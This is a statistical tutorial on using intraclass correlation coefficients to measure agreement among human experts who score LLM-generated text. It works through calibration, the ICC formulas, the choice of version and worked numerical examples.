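# Using intraclass correlation to check agreement among human raters of LLM-generated text after a calibration phase

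## Why several experts score the same model outputs, and what agreement means

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how closely several people agree when they score the same things. Researchers who evaluate text from large language models (LLMs) often report it as evidence that readers can trust their experts' scores. It normally falls between 0 and 1, and a higher value means closer agreement.

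In a typical evaluation, three physicians read the same 30 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays and score each one for accuracy from 1 to 5. The evaluators want to know whether the scores depend on who gave them. If a summary that got a 4 from one physician would have got a 2 from another, the 4 reflects the physician more than the summary. The ICC is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than from the physicians or noise.

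In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis*, three vitiligo specialists scored 30 LLM-written clinical reports on a 5-point scale in four dimensions, including accuracy of the diagnosis and suitability of the treatment. The ICCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.80.

Shrout and Fleiss pointed out in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979) that human judgments are especially prone to measurement error, and a team can't tell how large that error is from a single set of scores. A low average from one physician could mean a weak model or a strict physician. Statisticians call this strictness severity, which is a rater's tendency to score lower than the other raters across all outputs. (An output is one piece of LLM-generated text that raters score, called a "subject" or "target" in statistics papers.) When several raters score the same outputs, the team can estimate severity and noise, and reduce both by averaging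 the scores.

### From rubric to model comparison

Raters usually start with a rubric, which gives the written definitions and scale points they apply. Zuo, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a fairly complete example in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*. They put 65 questions from the public about concussion and brain injury to five chatbots and had five raters score all 325 responses. On their accuracy scale, 1 meant a largely wrong or misleading answer with major omissions, 3 a partly correct answer with important limitations, and 5 a complete answer in line with clinical guidelines. For each question, two of the investigators also listed what the guidelines say a good answer should contain, and the raters worked from that list.

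Next the raters try the rubric on a calibration set, a small pilot set of outputs that they score and then discuss. Zuo and colleagues kept the pilot responses out of the final analysis. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* did the same, and its raters reviewed a calibration response again whenever two accuracy scores differed by two or more points. It makes sense to leave these scores out because raters who have just discussed a response will tend to agree about it, and that agreement is weak evidence of how they will score the next one.

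Each rater then scores the main set of outputs alone, and the results are based on these scores. In the concussion study, the raters did not know which chatbot had produced each response, and the responses came in random order. Scoring alone is fairer, and the ICC also depends on it. Matching scores are meant to reflect something in the output, but if raters confer, their scores may match only because they conferred.

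After scoring, the team computes the ICC, averages the raters' scores for each output and compares the models on those averages. In Zuo and colleagues' study, the ICC ranged from 0.83 for empathy to 0.89 for accuracy. These values describe the reliability of one rater's scores, but the study compared chatbots on the mean of five raters' scores, which is more reliable. The published ICCs therefore, if anything, understate the reliability of the scores used in the comparison. Shrout and Fleiss observed that investigators typically use the mean because individual ratings are too unreliable, and they advised using a pilot reliability study to decide how many raters to use.

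Raters can also agree on which of two sets of texts is better when their ICC is only moderate. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators scored summaries written by people and by ChatGPT-4o. Their ICC for overall impression was 0.64, reflecting considerable disagreement about individual summaries, but each evaluator scored the human summaries higher on average, by 0.65, 0.58 and 0.87 points. A team that only wants to rank two systems can therefore accept a lower ICC than a team that plans to act on the score of a single summary.

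### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far other raters of the same kind would reproduce the scores. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, express it as the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. They illustrate it with invented measurements of how far six patients' spines bend. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43. The true values are unknown when people score LLM summaries, so the ICC estimates this ratio by comparing how much the raters differ about the same output with how much the outputs differ from one another.

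Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the scores as measures of the intended quality. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, uses a bathroom scale to explain how validity differs from reliability. Weighing people to find their heights gives repeatable numbers that even correlate with height, but they are still weights. The post adds that reliability sets an upper limit on validity, since a measurement that comes out differently every time cannot measure anything well.

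The same can happen with the three physicians if they all give high accuracy scores to summaries that read smoothly and none of them checks the drug doses against the chart. Their ICC could be excellent, and calibration might even raise it if they learned from the discussion to reward smoothness. In the concussion study, the list of what guidelines require was a step toward validity, while the calibration session served mainly to increase agreement among the raters. Zuo and colleagues describe their scores as expert ratings, which do not establish that patients understood the answers.

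### Why a simpler number will not do

Two more familiar statistics seem to do the same job as the ICC. One is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely paired scores follow a straight line. Here are invented accuracy scores from two physicians for five summaries.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physician B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

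Physician B always scores exactly one point lower than Physician A. If the hospital accepts summaries that score 4 or more, Physician A accepts two of the five and Physician B accepts one. Their Pearson correlation is still 1.00, the highest possible, because the formula subtracts each physician's mean from that physician's scores, which removes any constant gap. The formula also removes differences in spread. For example, a rater who gives 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with a colleague who gives the same outputs 1, 3 and 5.

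For the scores in the table, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater is 0.72. This version counts differences in severity as error. Although the two physicians never agree, the value is this high because the summaries differ from one another by more than the physicians do. The consistency version ignores constant differences in severity and gives 1.00, as Pearson does, so a reader who sees only "ICC" cannot tell whether a strict rater has lowered the number.

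The other candidate is percent agreement, the proportion of outputs to which two raters give the same score. It reflects the constant gap (agreement in the table above is 0%) but doesn't account for how much the outputs differ. Suppose two raters score ten outputs from one model and ten from another.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
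| Similar outputs, rater A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Similar outputs, rater B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Varied outputs, rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Varied outputs, rater B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Agreement is 80% both times, and the disagreements are identical. With the varied outputs, the raters can clearly tell good from bad, and the single-rater ICC is 0.96. With the similar outputs, both raters gave a 4 every time except on two outputs, where only one of them did, and the ICC is slightly below zero. These scores don't show that the raters can detect differences in quality, though they might be able to if the outputs differed more.

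A milder form of this occurs in real data. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists scored 180 LLM answers about sexually transmitted infections. They agreed on 95% of the accuracy scores and 86% of the completeness scores, and were never more than one point apart. The ICC was 0.79 for both. The specialists disagreed roughly a third as often on accuracy as on completeness, so the accuracy scores must also have varied much less from answer to answer for the two ICCs to match.

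Percent agreement also depends on what researchers count as a match. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians rating hospital summaries gave exactly the same rating 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question. When ratings one level apart also count as agreement, the range is 63% to 88%.

### Kappa and alpha

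Many evaluations report either Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside the ICC. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters' agreement on categories exceeds the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale, and tables with missing scores.

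The Google post shows why agreement scores need a correction for chance. In its example, two people label images without looking at them. Each rolls a die and answers "yes" only on a six. They will agree 72% of the time, nearly always on "no", but their expected kappa is zero. If each rolls two dice and answers "yes" only on a double six, agreement rises to about 95% (the post mistakenly prints 85%), even though their answers still don't depend on the images.

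Kappa suits yes-or-no judgments. Zuo and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, for their safety rating and the ICC for the numerical scales. On an ordered scale, researchers often weight kappa so that a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This quadratic weighting brings kappa very close to the absolute-agreement ICC, which also uses squared differences. In the sexual health study, the weighted kappa and the ICC matched to two decimal places in all six dimensions, so reporting both added little.

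Two agreement coefficients for the same scores can differ widely because one describes individual ratings and the other describes the mean of several raters. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) reports both alpha and an ICC for human scores of LLM responses. For correctness, alpha was 0.61 and the ICC was 0.90. For clarity, alpha was 0.22 and the ICC was 0.62. The alphas describe individual ratings, while the ICCs describe the mean of five raters, and averaging accounts for most of the difference. A reader who saw only the ICC for clarity could overestimate how much the individual raters agreed.

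### Where the coefficient comes from

The ICC began in biology. Fisher (1925), in the first edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, introduced it through measurements of pairs of brothers. If it matters which brother is older, a researcher can put the elder brothers in one column and the younger in another, each with its own mean, and correlate the columns. Fisher called this an interclass correlation. If birth order is unknown or irrelevant, the researcher can treat all the brothers as one class with a common mean and calculate an intraclass correlation. The common mean distinguishes the ICC from Pearson's coefficient. If one of two physicians consistently scores a point lower than the other, the lower scores tend to fall below the common mean and the higher scores above it, which reduces the ICC.

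Fisher also showed that the intraclass correlation coefficient equals the fraction of the total variance due to whatever the members of a class have in common. Evaluators of LLM text use this definition today, treating each output as a class and its scores as the members.

Koo and Li date the intraclass correlation coefficient to Fisher "in 1954", but that is the year of a much later edition of his book. The 1925 edition already covers it in full, and the idea was not new even then. Fisher credits the biologist James Arthur Harris with a shortcut for large classes, such as 100 pods from each tree, and Harris (1913) had used the term in the title of a paper, *On the calculation of intra-class and inter-class coefficients of correlation*.

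Raters fit Fisher's scheme less well than brothers do. When the same three physicians score every summary, the analyst can identify each physician, estimate how severely each one scores, and must decide whether differences in severity count as error. Bartko (1966), in *The Intraclass Correlation Coefficient as a Measure of Reliability*, worked out the coefficient for sets of ratings and urged caution about applying the simple definition to analyses that remove the differences between raters. Shrout and Fleiss later described six forms of the ICC and gave rules for choosing among them. In their example, with four judges scoring six targets, the six forms gave values from 0.17 to 0.91. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, reviewed the forms and extended the methods of inference for them. Koo and Li count ten forms in McGraw and Wong's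 scheme. Both Shrout and Fleiss's notation and McGraw and Wong's are still in use, so one paper's ICC(2,1) and another's ICC(A,1) come from the same formula.

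## Statistical theory: computing the coefficient from a table of scores

Every form of the ICC is computed from a table with one row for each output and one column for each rater. The analyst divides the variance in the scores into differences between rows, differences between columns, and a remainder. The forms differ in which of these parts count as error, and in whether the result describes one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores.

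Here are invented scores on a 5-point scale.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Mean | 3.33 | 3.17 | 2.33 | 2.94 |

Rater C always scores exactly one point lower than rater A. Rater B is about as lenient as A overall but scores a few outputs differently.

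### What goes into a score

The usual model treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + output effect + rater effect + remainder

The output effect is how far an output's average score is above or below the overall mean. The rater effect is the rater's severity or leniency, which applies equally to every output. The remainder is the part of the score that the overall mean and these two effects don't explain. For example, rater B gave output 5 a score of 3. The overall mean is 2.94, output 5 averages 0.94 below that mean, and rater B averages 0.22 above it, so these three parts add up to 2.22. The remainder is 0.78, the largest in the table.

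B may have liked something in output 5 that the others didn't, or may have read it carelessly. Statisticians call the first an interaction between rater and output and the second noise. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that nobody can separate the two when each rater scores each output only once. To separate them, B would have to score output 5 again. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that the coefficient can be calculated without separating them, because two independent, normally distributed errors add up to a single normally distributed error.

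Many statistics papers call the overall mean plus the output effect the "true score", which can mislead. Shrout and Fleiss define it as the mean of many repeated ratings of the same target, which may not match the quality named in the rubric. The model also requires the errors in different scores to be independent, so the raters have to score alone. If they talked one another into a mistake, the calculation would count it as a property of the output.

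Each part of the model except the overall mean has a variance, and the ICC is a ratio of these variances:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + error variance)

### From scores to variances

The analyst can't observe the effects directly, since even an output's mean score contains some noise. The standard method, analysis of variance, first computes mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently. Below, n is the number of outputs (6) and k is the number of raters (3).

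**MSR** is the mean square for outputs. The R stands for rows, not raters. The squared distances of the six output means from the overall mean add up to 7.204. Multiplying this sum by k gives 21.611, and dividing that by n − 1 = 5 gives 4.322.

**MSC** is the mean square for raters (the columns). The squared distances of the three rater means from the overall mean add up to 0.574. Multiplying by n gives 3.444, and dividing that by k − 1 = 2 gives 1.722.

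**MSE** is the mean square for the remainder. The 18 squared remainders add up to 1.889, and dividing by (n − 1)(k − 1) = 10 gives 0.189.

**MSW** is the mean square within outputs. It uses the distance of each score from the mean score for its output, so it includes both differences in rater severity and the remainder. The sum of squares is 3.444 + 1.889 = 5.333, and dividing by n(k − 1) = 12 gives 0.444.

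Each mean square estimates a different mixture of the three variances.

| Mean square | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | 4.322 | k × output variance + remainder variance |
| MSC | 1.722 | n × rater variance + remainder variance |
| MSE | 0.189 | remainder variance |
| MSW | 0.444 | rater variance + remainder variance |

Liljequist and colleagues consider these relations the key to understanding the ICC and complain that medical and psychological articles seldom quote them. The first is the least obvious. An output's mean score contains its output effect plus the average of k remainders, and that average has 1/k of the variance of a single remainder. Multiplying the variance of the mean scores by k gives the expression in the table. That expression omits rater variance because the same three people scored every output, so rater C's strictness lowers all six means equally.

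The three variances follow by subtraction:

- output variance = (MSR − MSE) / k = 4.133 / 3 = 1.378
- rater variance = (MSC − MSE) / n = 1.533 / 6 = 0.256
- remainder variance = MSE = 0.189

They add up to 1.822. Differences between outputs make up 76% of this total, differences in severity 14% and the remainder 10%.

These are estimates, and another six outputs would give different ones. To see how such estimates behave, Liljequist and colleagues simulated 10,000 tables of 20 subjects and three measurements from a population with an ICC of 0.8. On average, the mean squares almost exactly matched their theoretical values. The average ICC differed slightly from 0.8, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, but this difference was small compared with how much the ICC varied between tables.

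### The six formulas

For a single rater, the absolute-agreement ICC counts both rater variance and remainder variance as error:

ICC(A,1) = 1.378 / (1.378 + 0.256 + 0.189) = 0.76

The consistency ICC leaves rater variance out:

ICC(C,1) = 1.378 / (1.378 + 0.189) = 0.88

The oldest form, ICC(1), is for studies in which each output has its own set of raters. Nobody can then tell a strict rater from a poor output, or severity from noise, so there is a single error variance, which MSW estimates. The output variance becomes (MSR − MSW) / k, or 1.293:

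ICC(1) = 1.293 / (1.293 + 0.444) = 0.74

If the team will use the mean of the three raters' scores, it divides the error variance by three. The average-rater version of ICC(1), written ICC(k), is then 0.90. The average-rater coefficients are 0.90 for absolute agreement and 0.96 for consistency.

Software usually goes straight from the mean squares to the ICC. Substituting the expressions for the variances and simplifying gives the formulas below.

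| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | (MSR − MSW) / [MSR + (k − 1)MSW] | 0.74 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSC − MSE)] | 0.76 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1)MSE] | 0.88 |
| ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | (MSR − MSW) / MSR | 0.90 |
| ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (MSC − MSE)/n] | 0.90 |
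| ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | (MSR − MSE) / MSR | 0.96 |

Authors often replace the k in an ICC's name with the number of raters, so ICC(2,3) is the absolute-agreement ICC for the mean of three raters' scores.

McGraw and Wong's ten forms need only these six formulas, according to the manual for Stata's *icc* command. The extra forms come from asking whether the raters are a sample from a larger population or the only raters of interest. The answer affects what the ICC means, and so which form a team should choose, but not its calculated value.

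The mean squares have several names too. Shrout and Fleiss write BMS, JMS, EMS and WMS for what the table calls MSR, MSC, MSE and MSW. Liljequist and colleagues use a third set of names, with "EMS" for the expected values of all the mean squares, so "EMS" has different meanings in two of the standard references.

Using the wrong error term can change the result considerably. *Metric Match* (2026), which deals with the reliability of LLMs as judges, prints MSE instead of MSW in both of its one-way formulas. Putting the MSE from the example into the paper's ICC(1,1) formula gives 0.88, the consistency value, instead of the correct 0.74. The paper's own analysis uses ICC(3,k), for which MSE is the right term.

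### How one strict rater separates the values

Most of the gap between 0.76 and 0.88 is due to rater C. Adding one point to each of C's scores makes them identical to A's. All six output means rise by the same third of a point, so MSR stays at 4.322. MSE doesn't change either, but MSC falls from 1.722 to 0.056. ICC(C,1) is still 0.88, while ICC(A,1) and ICC(1) both rise to 0.89. Liljequist and colleagues interpret the consistency ICC as an estimate of what the reliability would be if the team could remove or correct for the raters' differences in severity.

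Absolute agreement is normally lower than consistency because it counts more things as error. After the correction it is very slightly higher, because MSC is now smaller than MSE. The formula for rater variance therefore gives −0.02, which reduces the denominator. The same thing happens in a Stata manual example with IQ scores from ten pairs of mothers and children. When the two group means differ by 3 points, absolute agreement is 0.720 and consistency is 0.714. When they differ by 15 points, absolute agreement falls to 0.49 and consistency stays at 0.714.

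ICC(1) is slightly lower than ICC(A,1) because its formula is designed for outputs that each have their own raters. In that design, some outputs would get stricter raters than others, and these differences in severity would inflate both MSR and MSW. Subtracting MSW from MSR would then remove their effect. In the example, the same three people scored every output, so differences in severity inflate MSW but not MSR. Subtracting MSW therefore lowers the estimate of output variance by a third of the rater variance, from 1.378 to 1.293. Liljequist and colleagues conclude that ICC(1) estimates nothing meaningful when the same raters score every output and differ in severity.

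The gap between absolute agreement and consistency is much wider in the data that Shrout and Fleiss used to compare their six forms. The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the scores, and the four judges' means range from 2.5 to 7.67. Calculated from Shrout and Fleiss's mean squares, the variance between judges is 5.2 and the variance between targets is 2.6, so scores vary more with the judge than with the target. The remainder variance is 1.0, which means that the judges largely agree about how the targets compare. For a single judge, absolute agreement is therefore 0.29 and consistency is 0.71.

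A formal test of whether the raters differ in severity divides MSC by MSE. In the six-output example the ratio is 9.1. If the raters were equally severe, a ratio this large would occur about six times in a thousand. The test becomes more sensitive as the number of outputs grows, so with several hundred outputs it can detect a difference in severity too small to matter. Liljequist and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the size of the rater variance. Its square root in the example is 0.51, so the raters typically differ from the average rater by about half a point on the 5-point scale.

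Averaging the three raters' scores narrows the gap between absolute agreement (0.90) and consistency (0.96). Another team of three would have its own strict and lenient members, and their differences would partly cancel in the mean, as random errors do.

### From one rater to several

A simple formula links each single-rater ICC to its average-rater version. When k people score the same output, the output effect is the same in every score, while the errors differ and partly cancel. The mean of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of one error. Let ρ be the single-rater ICC, and express the variances as shares of their total, so that the output variance is ρ and the error variance is 1 − ρ. After averaging, the ICC is

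ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

and multiplying top and bottom by k gives

average-rater ICC = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown each published in 1910. For absolute agreement in the example, it gives 3 × 0.756 / (1 + 2 × 0.756) = 0.90, the same as the direct calculation. It works for both consistency and absolute agreement because averaging divides rater variance and remainder variance by the same number.

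The formula also gives the predicted reliability of a panel of a different size. In the example, one rater's scores have an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.76. The mean of two raters' scores would have an ICC of 0.86, of three 0.90, of five 0.94 and of ten 0.97. Going from one rater to two adds 0.10, while going from five to ten adds 0.03.

A team planning a study usually has the opposite problem. It knows how reliable the scores must be and wants to know how many raters to hire. Solving the formula for the number of raters, m, needed to reach a target T gives

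m = T(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − T)]

A target of 0.95 with ρ = 0.756 gives 6.1, so the team needs seven raters. When the single-rater ICC is low, the number of raters needed rises steeply and small errors in ρ matter. The Stata manual applies the formula to Shrout and Fleiss's data, with a single-rater ICC of 0.17 and a target of 0.90, and gets 44 raters, but the unrounded ICC of 0.1657 gives 46. The uncertainty in ρ is usually much larger than this rounding error, so Shrout and Fleiss advise planning with the lower limit of its confidence interval instead of the estimate.

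The prediction also depends on the new raters being like the old ones. If a team trains three raters on a calibration set and later adds two who missed the training, it can't use the ICC of the first three to predict how reliable the mean of all five will be.

Readers of published studies can use the formula in reverse, to recover the reliability of one rater from that of an average:

single-rater ICC = average-rater ICC / [k − (k − 1) × average-rater ICC]

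Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean ratings but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability by this formula was only 0.23. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* reports five-rater ICCs of 0.90 for correctness and 0.62 for clarity, which imply single-rater values of 0.64 and 0.25, close to the paper's Krippendorff's alphas. Zuo and colleagues report single-rater ICCs of 0.83 to 0.89, which imply values of 0.96 to 0.98 for their five-rater means.

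With enough raters, the average-rater ICC approaches 1 almost regardless of how well individuals agree. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 players of a rating game scored the same six items. For accuracy, the absolute-agreement ICC for one player was 0.31, which most people would call poor, while the consistency ICC for the mean of all 265 was 0.99. The players' mean score separates the six items almost perfectly, even though any one player's score is a weak guide to them.

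### The same number as Cronbach's alpha

Some evaluations report Cronbach's alpha for their raters. (It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.) Psychologists normally use it for questionnaires, to estimate how reliably the total of several items separates the people who answer them. If the raters take the place of the items and the outputs take the place of the people, the formula is

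alpha = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the raters' variances) / (variance of the outputs' total scores)]

In the example, the scores of raters A, B and C have variances of 1.467, 1.767 and 1.467, which add up to 4.700. The six outputs' total scores are 14, 11, 10, 8, 6 and 4, and their variance is 12.967. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 4.700 / 12.967), or 0.96, the same as ICC(C,k).

The two are always equal for a complete table. Each output's total is k times its mean, and the variance of the totals works out as k × MSR, here 3 × 4.322 = 12.967. The raters' variances measure each rater's scores around that rater's own mean, which takes out severity and leaves the output and remainder terms. Their sum is MSR + (k − 1)MSE, here 4.322 + 2 × 0.189 = 4.700. Putting both into the formula gives

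alpha = [k / (k − 1)] × [(k − 1)(MSR − MSE) / (k × MSR)] = (MSR − MSE) / MSR

which is the formula for ICC(C,k).

Cronbach's alpha therefore does not measure differences in severity between raters. On a longer scale, rater C could score every output five points lower than A and alpha would still be 0.96. Alpha also describes the reliability of the raters' mean score, so it tends to rise as the panel grows. It equals ICC(3,k), so a paper that gives both for the same scores reports the same result twice.

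### Why an estimate can fall below zero

The true ICC is a ratio of variances, so it can't be negative, and *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* treats the ICC as never less than zero. But the estimate is calculated by subtraction, so it is negative whenever MSR is smaller than MSE, or smaller than MSW for ICC(1).

In the earlier example, where two raters gave a 4 to nearly all of ten similar outputs, MSR is 0.089 and MSE is 0.111, so the estimated output variance is −0.011 and the consistency ICC is −0.11. Both are negative because the output means differ slightly less than expected from the raters' disagreements alone.

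Chance can easily produce a negative estimate. If the raters saw no difference between the outputs, MSR and MSE would both estimate the remainder variance, and MSR would be smaller at least half the time. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value "simply a bad (unfortunate) estimate" and say that it is more likely when there are few subjects. In the one-way model, the estimate is negative whenever MSR is smaller than MSW. This follows from the formula in the Stata manual, although the manual mistakenly states that the one-way estimates cannot be negative.

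A negative estimate can also reflect a real conflict between raters. The estimated output variance, (MSR − MSE) / k, equals the average covariance between pairs of raters, which is negative when outputs that one rater scores high tend to get low scores from another. If one of two raters likes long, detailed summaries and the other likes short ones, their scores will be negatively correlated, even if they score more outputs.

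The true ICC can be negative in Shrout and Fleiss's model for the case where the raters are the only ones of interest. The model requires the raters' particular reactions to any one output to add up to zero, so with two raters, one person's reaction is always the exact opposite of the other's. This makes the reactions negatively correlated, and if they are strong enough, the true ICC is negative. Liljequist and colleagues reject this requirement as artificial because the reactions of a few actual raters will generally not add up to zero. Dropping it simplifies the theory and leaves the formulas for the estimates unchanged.

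The lowest possible single-rater consistency ICC is −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of raters. The limit is −1 with two raters and −0.5 with three, because a larger group cannot all disagree with one another as completely as two raters can. The average-rater version has no lower limit because its denominator, MSR, can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Software packages and papers differ in how they handle negative estimates. *ICCDesign* (2026), an R package, reports them unchanged. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) replaces them with zero because its method requires the square root of the ICC. A reported ICC of exactly 0.00 may therefore be a negative estimate that was replaced with zero, which readers can check from the mean squares.

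## Statistical theory: choosing the version that fits the rating design

The six formulas gave values from 0.74 to 0.96 for one table of 18 scores, so a team could compute all of them and report the highest. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022) warn against this in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, the chapter version of their updated guidelines. They say a team should choose the formula based on how it intends to use the ratings. A team can make that choice before it sees any scores.

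### From the study plan to a version

The choice of ICC depends first on which raters scored which outputs. If the same three physicians score all 30 summaries, the design is complete. If several physicians score each summary but no physician scores more than one, only the one-way ICC(1) is available. Designs in which raters score different but overlapping sets of outputs are incomplete.

Guidelines disagree about which model fits some rating designs. Koo and Li recommend the one-way model for a study at several hospitals where distance keeps raters from seeing one another's patients. But each of those raters scores many patients, so the design is crossed, with missing cells, under ten Hove and colleagues' definition. Treating it as one-way discards information about how severely each rater scores.

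The choice also depends on how the scores will be used. A hospital that accepts only summaries above a pass mark needs absolute agreement. If it only wants to rank the summaries, and the same physicians scored them all, consistency is enough. Many evaluators do both without noticing. For example, a paper might rank three models, which requires consistency, and then call the best one safe because it averaged 4.2 out of 5, which requires absolute agreement.

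A single coefficient may be too imprecise when ratings are judged against a pass mark. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the absolute-agreement ICC corresponds to a pass mark at the mean score, where raters' errors most easily change a decision. Decisions are more dependable when the pass mark is far from the mean.

The choice between a single-rater and an average-rater ICC depends on whether the scores used after the reliability study will come from one rater or be averaged over several. In one example, six raters assessed the communication skills of 29 clinicians in training, with two raters per clinician. In practice, one rater would decide whether a clinician's skills were sufficient, so the right coefficient was the single-rater ICC(A,1), even though the study had two scores for each clinician. A hospital that tests an LLM with three physicians and then has one physician check each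 summary also needs the single-rater version. A study that compares chatbots on the mean of five raters' scores needs the average-rater version.

| Who scored the outputs | Scores compared with a fixed standard | Outputs only ranked or compared |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters scored all of them | ICC(A,1) or ICC(A,k) | ICC(C,1) or ICC(C,k) |
| Overlapping sets of raters | ICC(A,1) or ICC(A,k) | ICC(Q,1) or ICC(Q,k) |
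| Separate raters for each output | ICC(1) or ICC(k) | ICC(1) or ICC(k) |

The Q versions are consistency coefficients for incomplete designs, worked through below.

A team should exclude the calibration set from the ICC calculation, whichever version it chooses. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that an ICC no longer measures reliability if it is computed from ratings that the raters have discussed and settled.

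### Fixed or random raters

Koo and Li also ask whether the raters are a random sample from a larger population or "the only raters of interest". If they are a random sample, the result applies to other raters with the same characteristics, such as years of experience. Otherwise, the raters are fixed, and the result applies only to them.

ICC notation has blurred the choice between random and fixed raters with the choice of whether to count differences in severity. Shrout and Fleiss paired random raters with absolute agreement in ICC(2,1) and fixed raters with consistency in ICC(3,1). McGraw and Wong added the missing combinations, but ten Hove and colleagues find that methodological papers still confuse the two choices. Researchers who report ICC(3,1) may have chosen it only to ignore severity, without meaning to treat their raters as fixed.

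Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed, and give three reasons:

- The raters in a study are hardly ever all the raters there could be. Other researchers, assistants or teachers could have learned to do the job.
- A fixed-rater ICC requires every rater to score every subject, and few studies have the money or time for that.
- An ICC generalizes from a sample to a population. If the raters already are the population, it is unclear what the generalization means.

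They apply this even to convenience samples, since anyone who repeated the study would probably use other raters. They also apply it to the US Supreme Court, because its membership changes, though slowly, and there are other candidates for its seats. The argument is persuasive for LLM evaluations, because readers of a study with three cardiologists want to know what other cardiologists would have said.

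A practical argument on the other side is that a handful of raters gives little information about a population of raters. Liljequist and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated groups of three raters. The true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The first group's raters deviate from the true scores by 1, 6 and −1 points on average, and the second group's by 10, 6 and −10. Both groups could have come from the same pool, although the second would be a very unlikely draw. The consistency ICC is 0.80 for both groups, but the absolute agreement ICC is 0.73 for the first, 0.42 for the second and 0.67 for the whole pool.

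Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, runs into the same problem with LLMs as the raters. In the tutorial's simulated data, three LLMs score 120 requests written by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions. The estimated severity variance between the LLMs is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore therefore accepts treating the raters as fixed as one option, provided that researchers limit their claims to the panel they used. Treating the raters as fixed raises the reliability of the mean score from 0.93 to 0.98, because the LLMs' lasting disagreements about particular requests then count as part of what the panel measures.

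In most human studies, the choice between fixed and random raters doesn't change the calculated values, because the formulas are the same. However, Ten Hove and colleagues point out that under the conventional fixed-rater model, the usual estimate of output variance is too low by a share of the interaction between raters and outputs. Correcting it requires either having each rater score each output more than once or assuming there is no interaction. Few teams collect repeat scores, so in practice they are choosing how far to generalize. The defensible course is to treat the raters as random and report the confidence interval, which will often be wide.

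### Computing all three versions first

Liljequist and colleagues advise computing ICC(1), ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) from the same table, rather than choosing a statistical model at the start, as is usual. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters probably differ little in severity and any of the three will do. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, differences in severity matter, ICC(1) is invalid, and the team should report the other two with their confidence intervals.

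Their worked example uses recordings from the back muscles of ten people on three days. The mean squares give ICCs of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, which are so close that there is no sign the readings shifted from day to day. In the six-output table, by contrast, one strict rater caused a clear gap between the ICCs.

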